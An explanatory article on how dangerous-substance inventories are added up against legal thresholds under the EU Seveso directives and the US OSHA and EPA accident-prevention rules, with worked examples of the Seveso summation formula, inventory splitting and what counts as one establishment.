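# Adding up and splitting hazardous inventories under the Seveso, OSHA and EPA threshold rules

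## What is a threshold quantity, and why does it matter how quantities are added?

A threshold quantity is the amount of a dangerous substance at which legal duties begin. Lawmakers use thresholds in the rules on major industrial accidents (large fires, explosions and toxic releases) because the full set of safety duties makes sense for a factory with fifty tonnes of chemicals but not for a swimming pool with a few drums. At or above the threshold, a site's operator must work out what could go wrong and maintain a documented programme to prevent it. Most of those duties do not apply below the threshold.

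More hazardous substances have lower threshold quantities. Under Annex I of the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), duties begin at 2,500 tonnes for petrol, at 10 tonnes for chlorine and at 0.15 tonnes for methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984.

A threshold quantity is a rough proxy for the size of the accident a site could have. It does not separate safe sites from dangerous ones, since nine tonnes of chlorine can do about as much harm as ten. How rough the proxy is depends a good deal on what the operator has to add up before comparing the total with the threshold.

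### Three sets of rules

The European directive is called Seveso III, after the Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. In the preamble, the European Union cites that accident and later ones at Bhopal, Toulouse and Buncefield, and says the aim is to protect human health and the environment. The directive has a lower and an upper tier of duties, each with its own thresholds, called "qualifying quantities". For chlorine, these are 10 and 25 tonnes. A lower-tier operator must tell the authorities what it holds and draw up a major-accident prevention policy. An upper-tier operator must also produce a safety report and emergency plans.

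In the United States, the Process Safety Management (PSM) standard protects workers from releases that present "serious danger to employees in the workplace". The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, issued it in 1992, and the current text is in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. An employer that reaches a threshold must analyse the hazards of the process, write operating procedures, train staff, maintain equipment and investigate incidents.

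The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Risk Management Program rule (the RMP rule) protects the environment and the public, which here excludes employees and contractors at the site. EPA published the list of substances and thresholds in 1994 and the main duties in 1996; both are now in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994). An operator above a threshold must coordinate with local emergency services and submit a risk management plan that includes a worst-case release. Unless the process qualifies for the lightest of three programme levels, the operator must also run accident-prevention and emergency-response programmes.

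These duties cost money, so operators can gain by staying under a threshold. In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), EPA proposed to drop or soften duties it had added two years earlier, and estimated that this would save operators roughly $235 million to $240 million a year. For small private firms, that comes to an average of $87,400 each over ten years. The proposal would not change how operators add quantities. A firm that never reaches the threshold avoids both the newer duties and the older ones. However, the Clean Air Act, the statute behind the RMP rule, also imposes a general duty to prevent accidental releases and limit their consequences, whatever the quantity.

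### What the number leaves open

A threshold such as "ten tonnes of chlorine" is incomplete until lawmakers have settled which substances an operator adds together, across which containers and places, and at what moment. This adding is called aggregation, and the boundary within which it happens is the unit of aggregation.

EPA's *General Applicability*, a guidance chapter for operators, gives the example of three reactors, connected or close together, that each hold 5,000 pounds of a different flammable liquid. OSHA adds the three amounts and applies its standard, because the total of 15,000 pounds is above its 10,000-pound threshold for flammables. EPA compares the amount of each liquid with that liquid's own threshold and regulates none of them. Neither agency adds different toxic substances together. The Seveso directive has a summation rule that does, by dividing the amount of each substance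 by its threshold and adding the resulting fractions.

Dilution also affects the count. For ammonia in water, EPA counts only the ammonia, so it takes 80,000 pounds of a 25 percent solution to reach the 20,000-pound threshold. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Threshold determination*, an operator may leave a toxic substance out of the count if it makes up less than one percent of a mixture.

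The Seveso rules add up quantities across an establishment, which is the whole location under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present. The OSHA and EPA rules add them up across a process, which is usually much smaller. A process is an activity whose vessels count as one if pipes or hoses join them (interconnected vessels) or if they are close enough for the same release to involve them (co-located vessels). EPA also sets an outer boundary, the stationary source, based on contiguous property, common control and industrial group. A big refinery can therefore be one establishment under Seveso but many processes under the OSHA and EPA rules.

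Adding up quantities also requires a rule for which containers count. A railcar parked on a private siding and used by an operator as a makeshift tank counts towards EPA's total. If a tank truck still has its tractor attached, only what the driver has already unloaded and what is in the hose count.

Stocks rise with each delivery and fall with use, and the thresholds apply to the peak. The directive refers to the maximum quantities that are "present or are likely to be present at any one time". In EPA's example, an operator fills a tank with 50,000 pounds four times a year, and the quantity counted is 50,000 pounds because no more than that could escape in a single event. Capacity that the operator never uses does not count, but room that might be used for emergency storage does. A plant can therefore use thousands of tonnes a year without reaching a threshold if its deliveries are small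 and frequent. A single large delivery can make the plant subject to the whole rule, and EPA allows no grace period.

Artificial intelligence laws that impose duties based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, have the same counting problem. Their drafters must decide which operations count toward one model, and a developer may be able to split up the work.

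### Twelve tonnes, in one tank or two

Suppose a flammable gas has a threshold of 10 tonnes under all three sets of rules. (The real thresholds differ.) An operator who keeps 12 tonnes in a single tank is over the threshold under all three. Now suppose the operator splits the same 12 tonnes between two tanks, with 6 tonnes in each.

If a pipe joins the tanks, the total is still 12 tonnes under every rule, or slightly more under EPA's, which also counts the gas in the pipe. A hose that workers attach only occasionally has the same effect, because one tank might rupture while the hose is on, or the hose might break during a transfer, and both tanks could then empty. An automatic shutoff valve between the tanks does not lower the total, because EPA assumes that the valve fails when it counts the gas.

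If the pipe between the two tanks is removed and they stay side by side, the total under the European directive doesn't change, because both tanks are still in one establishment. Under the American rules, the total now depends on whether one accident could involve both tanks. EPA tells operators to consider a fire that spreads, an explosion that throws metal fragments, or a vehicle that runs into several containers, and to assume bad conditions, such as a late fire brigade or a failed water supply. One accident could normally involve two tanks of flammable gas a few metres apart, so they count as 12 tonnes. But if a wall between them would contain the blast, EPA accepts them as separate. EPA gives credit for a wall but not for a valve or a fire brigade, probably because a wall works without anything having to move or anyone having to arrive.

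When the tanks are a kilometre apart on the same site, the European and US results now differ. The European total stays at 12 tonnes. The directive lets an operator leave out a remote stock only if it is no more than 2 percent of the threshold (here 200 kilograms) and could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. Each tank holds 6 tonnes, thirty times that limit. In the United States, the operator now has two processes with 6 tonnes in each, and neither reaches the threshold.

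EPA does not set a distance beyond which vessels count as separate processes. It refers operators to their professional judgement and the local fire department, and notes that two vessels at opposite ends of a warehouse might count as one process, while the same vessels equally far apart outdoors would not. Other vessels located between two distant ones can also link them into one larger process if they hold regulated substances above their own thresholds.

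In the last case, the tanks are side by side again, but one now belongs to a second, unrelated company. Under the Seveso directive an establishment has one operator, so each company counts only its own 6 tonnes. The directive's preamble calls on operators of neighbouring establishments to exchange information where an accident at one could worsen an accident at the other, but they do not add their stocks together. EPA likewise treats two companies on one site as two stationary sources, whoever owns the land and even if a pipe connects their equipment. EPA wrote that guidance for companies that each already exceed a threshold, but the same boundary would seem to leave both 6-tonne tanks outside the RMP rule.

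OSHA's position, set out in the Federal Register (2007), is close to EPA's. OSHA counts the quantity within contiguous areas controlled by "an employer, or group of affiliated employers".

### Distance and paper

Splitting means dividing an inventory or an activity so that each part stays below a threshold, whether or not the parts are physically independent. It includes both separating the parts by a kilometre of empty ground and selling one of them to another company. Under the American rules, these can have the same effect on the operator's legal position, but only the distance can help keep an accident from spreading between the parts.

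American regulators openly accept physical separation as a reason not to add quantities together. When OSHA proposed the PSM standard in 1990, companies asked whether they would have to add up every pound of a chemical across a whole plant. OSHA replied that it had never intended this. It wrote that if a plant holds more than the threshold in total but uses the chemical in small amounts around the site, a catastrophic release of all of it "would be unlikely". OSHA kept this view in the final 1992 standard.

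In the non-binding guidelines attached to the standard, OSHA suggests that employers, particularly small ones, order smaller shipments and keep their stocks below the threshold. It suggests that those who cannot do so consider "dispersing inventory to several locations on site", provided that a release in one location would not cause a release in another.

This makes sense because if fire cannot reach the second tank, the worst single accident involves 6 tonnes instead of 12. Still, in the 2007 notice OSHA supports the argument with its own stated belief and with approving comments from Shell, BP and Union Carbide, all of which stood to gain from a narrow count, and gives no accident figures. The European Union instead made the operator count across the whole establishment, regardless of distance.

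Dividing an inventory only on paper has no such justification, and the American agencies block the simplest way of doing it. An operator cannot put two tanks in separate subsidiaries and count them separately, because OSHA adds together the holdings of affiliated employers, and EPA looks at corporate control regardless of who manages which part of the site. It is harder to apply the rules when the operator sells one tank to an unaffiliated company. The tanks, the pipe and the 12 tonnes can stay where they were, and a single break in the pipe could still empty both tanks.

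## How does the Seveso summation rule add different substances?

Operators can also spread a hazard across substances. A site might hold ten toxic chemicals, each at 90 percent of its own threshold. If the law compared each chemical only with its own threshold, the site would have no duties, although it would hold nine times as much, relative to the thresholds, as a site that just reaches one.

The Seveso directive closes this gap with the summation rule in note 4 to Annex I, which helps determine which sites the directive covers and in which tier. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), the directive covered 11,059 establishments in 2022, about 43 percent of them in the upper tier.

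### The formula and the two lists of thresholds

An operator starts by comparing each substance with its own threshold. If one of them reaches it, the site is in that tier and there is nothing to add up. If none does, the European Union makes the operator check whether

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the quantity in tonnes of a substance or category of substances, and Q is its threshold. The operator calculates the sum twice, once with the lower-tier thresholds in column 2 of the annex (QL in the directive) and once with the upper-tier thresholds in column 3 (QU). A total of 1 or more meets the test for that tier.

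The thresholds come from two lists. Part 1 sets them for hazard categories. The second category of acutely toxic substances, for example, has thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes. Part 2 names 48 substances or groups of substances and gives them their own thresholds, which replace those of the category. Chlorine belongs to that toxic category, but its own thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes. A substance's own threshold can also be higher than its category's. Certain weak bleach solutions have a threshold of 200 tonnes instead of the 100 for their aquatic category. For seven named substances, including propylamine and methyl acrylate, the lower thresholds of the stricter flammable categories apply if the operator keeps the substance hot or pressurised enough to fall into those categories.

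Many of the practical details come from the Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018). The group advises the Commission, but its answers are not legally binding. Nobody can invoke them in court as the Commission's official position, and only the European Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Directive.

According to one of these answers, when an entry in Part 2 covers several substances, the operator adds their tonnes and needs no fractions. Entry 33 lists seventeen carcinogens, with thresholds of 0.5 and 2 tonnes for all of them together. A site with 1.2 tonnes of hydrazine and 1.2 tonnes of dimethyl sulphate is therefore in the upper tier, although it has less than 2 tonnes of each. Petroleum products work the same way, so 1,500 tonnes of petrol and 1,500 tonnes of diesel total 3,000 tonnes, above the lower-tier threshold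 of 2,500.

The entry for dioxins and furans uses a sum weighted by toxicity. Its threshold is 1 kilogram of TCDD, the most toxic dioxin, and the operator multiplies the mass of every other compound by a toxicity factor before adding it. The lowest factor is 0.0003, so about 3,300 kilograms of a compound with that factor count as 1 kilogram of TCDD.

A few named substances, such as methyl isocyanate, have only an upper-tier threshold. The expert group considers that all the duties begin at that quantity. These substances have no column 2 figure to divide by, so the formula doesn't cover them in the lower-tier sum.

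### Three separate sums

Note 4 requires separate sums of the fractions for health hazards (mainly acute poisoning), physical hazards (explosion, fire and oxidation) and environmental hazards (harm to aquatic life). With two tiers, that makes six sums. A site is in a tier if any of its three sums for that tier reaches 1.

A substance with several hazards enters several sums. White phosphorus is toxic, ignites in air and is very harmful to aquatic life. Its lower-tier thresholds are 50 tonnes for the first two hazards and 100 tonnes for the third. An operator comparing white phosphorus on its own with a threshold uses the lowest figure, 50 tonnes. Each sum uses the threshold for its own hazard group, so 30 tonnes count as 0.6 for health, 0.6 for physical hazards and 0.3 for the environment. Adding these fractions to get 1.5 would count the same 30 tonnes three times.

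A named substance, however, keeps its own threshold in every sum. The expert group treats chlorine as both toxic and harmful to aquatic life, and divides its tonnage by 10 in both sums. Five tonnes of chlorine therefore add 0.5 to the environmental total, while 5 tonnes of an unnamed substance in the same aquatic category add 0.05.

Part 1 also has a section for other hazards, mostly dangerous reactions with water, but note 4 does not include it in any of the three sums. The European Commission's *Council Directive 96/82/EC as amended by Council Directive 2003/105/EC* (2008), a set of agreed answers on the previous directive, explains that substances that react violently with water and substances that give off toxic gas in water have "fundamentally distinct" hazards. Operators therefore added up each kind separately. If the same reading holds today, a site could have 90 tonnes of the first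 kind and 45 tonnes of the second, each at 90 percent of its threshold, and stay outside the directive.

### Three examples with numbers

Ethylene oxide and propylene oxide are named substances that both have thresholds of 5 and 50 tonnes. A company with quantities of each just below the lower threshold, such as 4 tonnes, argued that the summation rule did not apply between named substances. The European Commission rejected this, and the Seveso Expert Group gives the same answer under the present directive:

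Lower tier: 4/5 + 4/5 = 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6

Upper tier: 4/50 + 4/50 = 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16

The site is in the lower tier. If the company's interpretation were right, the site could have held just under the threshold quantity of every named substance without having any duties.

The second example deals with mixtures of named and unnamed substances. The expert group gives only the formula, so suppose that a site has 4 tonnes of chlorine, 35 tonnes of unnamed chemicals in the second toxic category, and 50 tonnes of unnamed chemicals in the stricter aquatic category. For the lower tier:

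Health: 4/10 + 35/50 = 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1

Environment: 4/10 + 50/100 = 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9

The health sum alone puts the site in the lower tier. The upper-tier sums are both far below 1: 0.335 for health (4/25 + 35/200) and 0.41 for the environment (4/25 + 50/200). An operator who wrongly used the threshold for chlorine's toxic category would get a health sum of (4 + 35)/50 = 0.78 and conclude that the directive did not apply.

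In the third example, a site has one substance, the flammable liquid o-xylene, under three sets of conditions. The site stores 5,000 tonnes at ambient temperature and 10 tonnes under raised pressure and temperature, and uses 5 tonnes above the boiling point. The expert group tells the operator to treat these as three different substances.

| Condition of the o-xylene | Tonnes | Lower-tier threshold | Lower-tier fraction | Upper-tier threshold | Upper-tier fraction |
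|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient temperature | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 50,000 | 0.10 |
| Raised pressure and temperature | 10 | 50 | 0.2 | 200 | 0.05 |
| Above its boiling point | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.10 |
| Total | 5,015 | | 1.7 | | 0.25 |

The site is in the lower tier even without the summation rule, because the 5,000 tonnes in ambient storage reach their threshold on their own. The sum matters for the upper tier, where it is only a quarter of what is needed. If the operator had to apply the strictest threshold to the whole stock, the upper-tier figure would be 5,015/50, or about 100. With only 2,000 tonnes in ambient storage, the lower-tier sum would be 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.1, and the site would be in the lower tier only because of the summation rule.

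Where conditions fluctuate, the expert group thinks it prudent to assume the worst ones. It is less definite about how to measure the maximum amount, which can mean the quantity an operator expects to hold, the capacity of the tanks or the quantity in the permit, depending on the site and national practice. Two identical sites in different countries could therefore put different numbers into the same formula.

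### From the 1996 directive to the present one

The rule was already in the previous directive, the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), usually called Seveso II. Operators and authorities found it confusing. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2001)624* (2001) called it "the source of many questions and misunderstandings" and proposed to rewrite it.

The original rule put toxic and eco-toxic substances in one sum. The Commission wanted to separate them while lowering the thresholds for eco-toxic substances. For the most severe class, the lower-tier threshold would fall from 200 to 100 tonnes. The Commission argued that the two hazards were dissimilar, and that adding them would bring an unreasonable number of new establishments under the directive. The 2003 amendment adopted the three sums, in nearly the words of today's note 4. With the new thresholds,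 a site with 30 tonnes of toxic substances and 50 tonnes of eco-toxic ones would have reached 1.1 in a joint sum. Its separate sums are 0.6 and 0.5, so the directive does not apply.

The argument about numbers of establishments is administrative, and the one about dissimilar hazards is only partly convincing. A site could have 45 tonnes of toxic liquids, 45 tonnes of oxidising liquids and 90 tonnes of substances in the stricter aquatic category. Each lower-tier sum would be 0.9, so 180 tonnes of dangerous substances would lead to no duties. But the oxidisers could feed a fire that releases the toxic liquids, and the water used to fight it could wash the aquatic pollutants into a river. Separate sums leave out such interactions. The memorandum itself describes how different hazards came close together in 2000, when explosions at S.E. Fireworks in Enschede, in the Netherlands, killed 22 people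 and damaged a nearby brewery with a large ammonia refrigeration system.

Enschede also exposed a problem with the numbers that go into the formula. Seveso II put all pyrotechnics in one category and did not make clear whether to count a firework's gross weight or only the explosive inside it. As a result, authorities could judge that S.E. Fireworks was outside the directive even though it was licensed for a large amount of fireworks. Under the 2003 text, the explosive content counts if the operator knows it, and otherwise the whole article does.

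In 2012 the European Union kept the formula but changed the categories. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), the main reason was a new European system for classifying chemicals that had no exact equivalents for the old classes "toxic" and "very toxic". Roughly, the very toxic substances, with thresholds of 5 and 20 tonnes, became the first category of acute toxicity, and the toxic ones, with thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes, became the second category and part of the third. The Commission wanted to include third-category substances that are toxic through the skin, but the final annex covers those that are toxic when inhaled and, if data on the other routes are missing, some that are toxic when swallowed.

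Such changes matter because reclassifying a chemical can change its threshold. When regulators moved chromium trioxide from "toxic" to "very toxic" under the old system, its lower-tier threshold fell from 50 to 5 tonnes, so each tonne counted ten times as much in the sum. The Commission proposed making anhydrous ammonia, boron trifluoride and hydrogen sulphide named substances with their old thresholds to avoid similar shifts in 2012.

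Some thresholds did change, such as the lower-tier threshold for highly flammable liquids that also react violently with water, like acetyl chloride. It was 5,000 tonnes under the old directive, because the water-reactive category was only for substances that fitted no other. The present annex has no such restriction and applies the lowest threshold among the liquid's hazard categories, which is 100 tonnes.

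### What one unit of hazard stands for

Dividing each quantity by its threshold puts all substances in a common unit, so they trade off at a fixed rate, however much of each is already on site. In the lower-tier health sum, an operator who removes 1 tonne of chlorine can add 5 tonnes of a chemical in the second toxic category that is not listed by name, without changing the total.

Without the summation rule, an operator could hold n substances, each just under its threshold Q, and stay below the thresholds even though the fractions q/Q added up to almost n. Under the rule, the sum must stay below 1 in each hazard group. Splitting a stock within one establishment doesn't lower the sum, because 12/Q equals 6/Q + 6/Q, or sixty fractions of 0.2/Q.

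An operator can't lower the total by describing the stock differently either. The expert group considers a warehouse holding 20 tonnes of substances in the most toxic category, where the thresholds are 5 and 20 tonnes. The operator claims that 16 tonnes are only in transit and should not count, which would leave 4 tonnes and no duties. The group counts all 20 tonnes, which puts the warehouse in the upper tier. It also says a chemical doesn't qualify for the much higher thresholds for petroleum products just because somebody will later add it to petrol. Alternative fuels are an exception, but they belong in the petroleum entry only if they are intended for use as fuel and have similar hazards.

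Physical changes affect the sum. A tonne of o-xylene above its boiling point counts as much towards the lower tier as 500 tonnes in ambient storage. The lower-tier threshold for consumer-type fireworks is 50 tonnes in their packaging, but drops to 10 tonnes when workers unpack them, unless the operator can show that the hazard is the same. These differences seem reasonable, since hot liquid and loose fireworks are more dangerous.

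The formula assumes that the threshold quantity of one substance is about as dangerous as that of another. The European Commission calls this principle "equivalence of harm" but has not always followed it. The principle would have given the carcinogens thresholds of about 5 and 20 tonnes. The Commission chose 0.5 and 2 tonnes because of public concern and incomplete data, so a tonne of these substances counts about ten times as much as it would under the principle.

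Petroleum products, by contrast, were given higher thresholds than a technical working group had recommended. The group proposed 2,000 and 5,000 tonnes, and the Commission raised these to 2,500 and 25,000 to spare industry and the authorities "undue burdens". In the upper-tier sum, a tonne of petrol therefore counts for a fifth of what it would under the working group's figure. The expert group adds that safety systems for petrol are highly standardised and that legislators wanted to keep small petrol stations out of the directive, a reason unrelated to how much damage a tonne of petrol can do.

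A more basic inconsistency in the annex is that the relative weight of two substances can change between tiers. Ethylene oxide has lower- and upper-tier thresholds of 5 and 50 tonnes, and chlorine has 10 and 25. A tonne of ethylene oxide therefore counts twice as much as a tonne of chlorine in the lower-tier sum (0.2 against 0.1) but half as much in the upper-tier sum (0.02 against 0.04). These ratios can't both be right if the thresholds measure only harm per tonne. The formula also assumes that harm grows in proportion to quantity, so that half a threshold of one substance and half of another are together as bad as a whole threshold of either. A total of 1.1 is a reasonable place to impose duties, but it's weak evidence that a site is more dangerous than one with a total of 0.9.

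### Small lots that do not count

Subdividing stock inside an establishment can lower the sum only through the exemption for small remote stocks. Note 3 to the annex limits this exemption to substances present "only in quantities equal to or less than 2 %" of the threshold. For chlorine, the limit is 200 kilograms in the lower-tier calculation and 500 in the upper-tier one. The stock must also be unable to start a major accident elsewhere at the establishment, so a small cylinder of flammable gas beside a large fuel tank counts towards the sum, however little it holds. The 1996 directive already included this 2% rule in almost the same words.

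The word "only" could mean that the total amount of the substance at the establishment must be within 2 percent, or that each separate lot must be. The Seveso Expert Group chooses the second reading, as the Commission and the member states did in 2008. An operator with 8 tonnes of chlorine in a tank can therefore leave out an isolated 200-kilogram lot at the other end of the site.

If a substance has several hazards, the operator applies the test separately in each sum. An isolated lot of 1.5 tonnes of white phosphorus counts in the health and physical sums, where the limit is 1 tonne, but not in the environmental sum, where the limit is 2 tonnes. Leaving a small lot out of the sums affects only whether the directive applies. An operator who has to write a safety report must still mention the small lots in it and, if the operator thinks they present no major-accident hazard, explain why.

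Applying the rule to each lot separately could leave a large stock uncounted. Suppose an operator keeps 12 tonnes of chlorine in sixty isolated lots of 200 kilograms, none of which could start a major accident elsewhere. Each lot is exactly at the 2 percent limit, so the operator counts none of the chlorine, although the site holds more than the 10-tonne threshold. If each lot held 210 kilograms, all sixty would count and the sum would be 1.26. This is an inference from the annex and the expert group's answer, neither of which limits the number of lots. The group does not discuss such a case.

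In practice, an operator would need a lot of space to do this and would have to accept awkward logistics. For flammable or explosive substances, the lots would have to be far enough apart that a fire or blast at one could not start a major accident at another. To that extent, the rule allows for real separation, as the American rules do for much larger quantities.

The condition is weaker for a toxic gas because it covers whether a lot could start an accident elsewhere, but not whether an accident elsewhere could release several lots at once. A leaking chlorine drum will not normally burst the next drum, but a fire in the building could burst both. The annex sets no minimum distance between separate lots, so an authority could treat all the drums in one building as a single lot. It could also reject the expert group's reading, which is not binding, and take "only" to refer to the total at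 the establishment. All 12 tonnes would then count.

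## What counts as one establishment in European law?

Sixty lots of chlorine count as a 12-tonne total only if they are all in one establishment. Article 3 of the 2012 directive defines an establishment as "the whole location under the control of an operator" where dangerous substances are present in at least one installation, including common or related infrastructures and activities. The sums in Annex I include only substances within that boundary, so a company that can draw the boundary differently gets a different total.

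### The definition phrase by phrase

The "whole location" includes the tanks and the ground between them. When the European Commission proposed the establishment as the unit, its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1994)4* (1994) included "all the remaining area under the control of the operator at that place", with its offices, marshalling yards, docks and piers. The European Union shortened this to "whole area" in the 1996 directive and changed it to "whole location" in 2012. Neither version sets a maximum size or distance.

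An operator is any person or company that operates or controls an establishment or installation. National law can also include anyone who has been delegated "decisive economic or decision-making power" over the plant's technical functioning. Land ownership is not part of the definition, so a company that leases its site is still the operator if it runs the plant.

An installation is a technical unit where the operator makes, uses, handles or stores dangerous substances. It includes the pipework, private railway sidings, unloading quays, jetties and warehouses that the unit needs. One establishment can have many installations, but under the European Union's 1996 annex the thresholds "relate to each establishment".

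The directive does not define "common or related infrastructures or activities". The phrase presumably covers things like a boiler house or a pipe rack that serves several units. Since these belong to a location under one operator's control, the phrase is most naturally read as including that operator's shared equipment in the establishment. It would be a stretch to read it as combining two operators' plants because they use the same boiler.

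Read literally, the European Union's definition of an establishment is circular. It depends on the "presence" of dangerous substances, which is defined as presence in quantities at or above the thresholds. A place is therefore an establishment only if it reaches a threshold, but nobody can tell whether it does without knowing where the establishment ends. The only workable approach is to draw the boundary first, based on location and control, and then add up the quantities inside it.

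### The 500-metre rule of 1982

The first Seveso directive, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 24 June 1982 on the major-accident hazards* (1982), applied duties to an "industrial activity" rather than an establishment. This meant either an operation in a listed type of plant, such as an oil refinery or a works that carries out chlorination, or the separate storage of certain substances.

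The headings of Annexes II and III set out which installations to add together. If installations belonging to the same manufacturer were less than "approximately 500 m" apart, their quantities always counted together. If they were farther apart, they counted together only when the distance was too short to rule out, in foreseeable circumstances, one of them making the accident hazard at another worse. (Article 5, on notifying the authorities, has a flat 500 metres without the "approximately".)

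Suppose a company had two chlorine stores with 6 tonnes in each. The 1982 threshold for the basic duties on stored chlorine was 10 tonnes. If the stores were 400 metres apart, the company had to count 12 tonnes. If they were a kilometre apart, it could count each store separately, unless the hazards still aggravated each other. This is similar to the American idea of co-located vessels, except that a fixed distance decided the nearer cases without case-by-case judgement.

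In 1986 a spill from the Sandoz plant in Basel reached the Rhine. The Council responded in 1988 by amending the directive to cover more warehouses (Farmer, 2012, *Manual of European Environmental Policy*). The amended storage annex, reproduced by Lexploria, kept the distance rule for groups of stores and dropped the word "approximately".

Also in 1988, the Commission and the national authorities began the review that led to the 1996 directive. In its 1994 proposal, the Commission called a list of plants that includes some undertakings and excludes others with identical hazards "inflexible and technically unsound". The final preamble, on EUR-Lex, is milder ("not an appropriate practice") but gives the same reason, that potential sources of major accidents could escape regulation. Under the original 1982 text, for example, a listed chemical works had to notify the authorities if it had 20 tonnes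 of phosgene, a poisonous gas. A separate warehouse with 30 tonnes did not, because phosgene was not among the nine entries for separate storage.

That is a good reason for dropping the list, but it doesn't explain why the distance rule went too. The Council could have abolished the list and still required manufacturers to add up the quantities held at nearby installations. The Commission's preamble gives no reason for dropping the 500-metre rule. Perhaps the drafters thought counting the whole site made it unnecessary.

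Within one site, the new unit is stricter, because two tanks a kilometre apart now count together whatever the risk of one affecting the other. Between sites, it can be laxer. Suppose a company has two chlorine stores, each holding 6 tonnes, on separate plots 400 metres apart with other people's houses in between. The 1982 rule added them up to 12 tonnes. Today they are added together only if the plots form one "whole location". If they don't, the company has no Seveso duties at either plot.

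The Commission's proposal would also have required authorities to total the stocks of neighbouring establishments, whoever ran them. If the total reached an upper-tier threshold and the sites' proximity made an accident more likely or more serious, every operator in the group would have had to write a safety report. The present directive has no such group total.

The change of unit affected the statistics. In a Commission report published by IPEX, the number of sites appears to fall in 2002. The Commission explains that in earlier years several installations at one establishment may have been counted as separate sites.

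### Roads, tenants, subsidiaries and pipes

Under Britain's 1999 regulations, two areas under the same person's control counted as one if only a road, railway or inland waterway separated them. New regulations replaced these on 1 June 2015, according to the page for *A guide to the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) 2015* (2015), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The current definitions, in *Part 1 Introduction* (2023) of the new regulations, have no such clause.

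The drafters probably had not changed their minds about roads. HSE's *FAQs by Regulation* refers to a government policy of copying out European directives where appropriate, and the directive has no road clause. A plant on both sides of a lane can still be one "whole location", and a lane does little to stop a fire or a gas cloud. But an operator who wants to count the two sides separately now has an argument that the 1999 wording ruled out.

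Several companies on an industrial park may share services. The Joint Research Centre (2012), the Commission's scientific service, gives the example of companies that jointly outsource maintenance or the internal emergency service. It asks who then takes full responsibility, legally and in practice, for preventing accidents.

Tenants that control their own plants count their chemicals separately, like the two companies with neighbouring tanks. If one company runs all the plants and the others only own the chemicals, the company running the plants is presumably the operator and has to count all of them.

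The Commission's 1994 proposal addressed shared sites by allowing an establishment to have several operators, "owing to the mixed ownership or control", and making them collectively responsible for complying. The present directive has no such rule and refers to the control of "an operator", in the singular. Some doubt remains, because a person who controls only an installation also qualifies as an operator, which suggests that one establishment could have several. The British definition avoids this doubt by referring only to the person in control of the establishment's operation.

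A parent company and its subsidiaries are separate legal persons, and the directive has no equivalent of OSHA's rule on affiliated employers. The count depends instead on who runs the plant. If the parent's managers decide how two subsidiaries operate their tanks, an authority could treat the parent as the operator of a single establishment. The authority's case would be stronger in a country whose law includes the clause on decisive decision-making power. If each subsidiary runs its own tanks, the text supports counting their inventories separately, even if they have the same shareholders. The 1982 rule had a similar weakness, since it added together only installations that belonged to the same manufacturer.

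HSE tells operators to count the contents of a pipeline inside the establishment and lets them exclude the rest, in line with the directive's exclusion of pipeline transport outside establishments. A kilometre of pipe 30 centimetres across holds about 35 tonnes of liquid propane, 70% of the 50-tonne lower-tier threshold for liquefied flammable gases. Because the directive excludes the pipeline between two sites, the pipeline alone is a weak reason to treat them as one establishment.

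Underground gas stores are hard to classify because their parts depend on each other but can be spread over a wide area. In guidance that uses the older British definition, HSE describes a storage site's salt cavities, processing facility and pipework as integrated and treats them as an installation. It also notes that the operator may not control some of the land. Control of the plant seems a more sensible test than control of all the land above the pipes, which could split one working installation into several parts.

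### What counts as present

The operator counts the dangerous substances present inside the boundary and those it can anticipate being there, including any that an accident could foreseeably generate. HSE therefore warns that a site with stocks below every threshold may still come under the regulations. HSE explains "reasonable to foresee" as what an average person believes could or might happen. It attaches no fixed probability to the phrase and accepts that operators of similar sites may reach different conclusions.

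Bleach and acid, for instance, give off chlorine when they mix. HSE tells operators to consider how close together such substances are and whether they are in large single volumes or many small packages. Spacing inside an establishment can therefore reduce the quantity counted for substances an accident might generate, but it has almost no effect on the quantity counted for substances already stored there.

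HSE also says that the regulations still apply to a site that keeps its stock in many small vessels, each well below 2 percent of the threshold, and that the operator must work out the total regardless of vessel size. This is hard to reconcile with the expert group's view that the 2 percent exemption applies to each lot. It seems to bring all sixty lots of chlorine back into the count, though HSE doesn't discuss vessels that are isolated from one another. An operator needs a risk assessment to use the exemption, because HSE sets no fixed separation distance.

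Short peaks count too, because the Seveso Expert Group finds no exemption in the directive for a site that exceeds a threshold for less than six months. An operator who plans such a peak must notify the authority a reasonable time before the stock rises. If the peak will reach the upper tier, the operator must also submit the safety report beforehand. The group suggests that operators whose stock briefly drops below a threshold may wish to keep complying, so that they don't have to submit everything again.

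The group treats aircraft differently, and does not count the fuel in their tanks towards an airport's total while they are on the ground. It does count kerosene in the airport's storage and distribution network. One reason it gives is that aircraft are on the ground only for a limited time. This is hard to reconcile with the answer on short peaks, and a busy airport has aircraft on the ground at all hours. The other reason, that the directive does not cover aviation safety, is more convincing.

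Operators have more room to argue about whether goods in transit count. Article 2 excludes transport and "directly related intermediate temporary storage" from the directive when they take place outside the establishments it covers. A warehouse operator could try the circular argument that, without the goods in transit, the stock is below the threshold, so the warehouse is not an establishment, so the goods in transit are outside any establishment and don't count.

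The expert group avoids the circularity by looking first at what the place is for. Its example is a warehouse with 20 tonnes of highly toxic substances, 16 of them supposedly in transit. The purpose of the warehouse is to store dangerous substances, and 20 tonnes are there continuously, even if individual drums come and go. The exclusion covers necessary stops in the transport chain, not a building designed and regularly used for storage.

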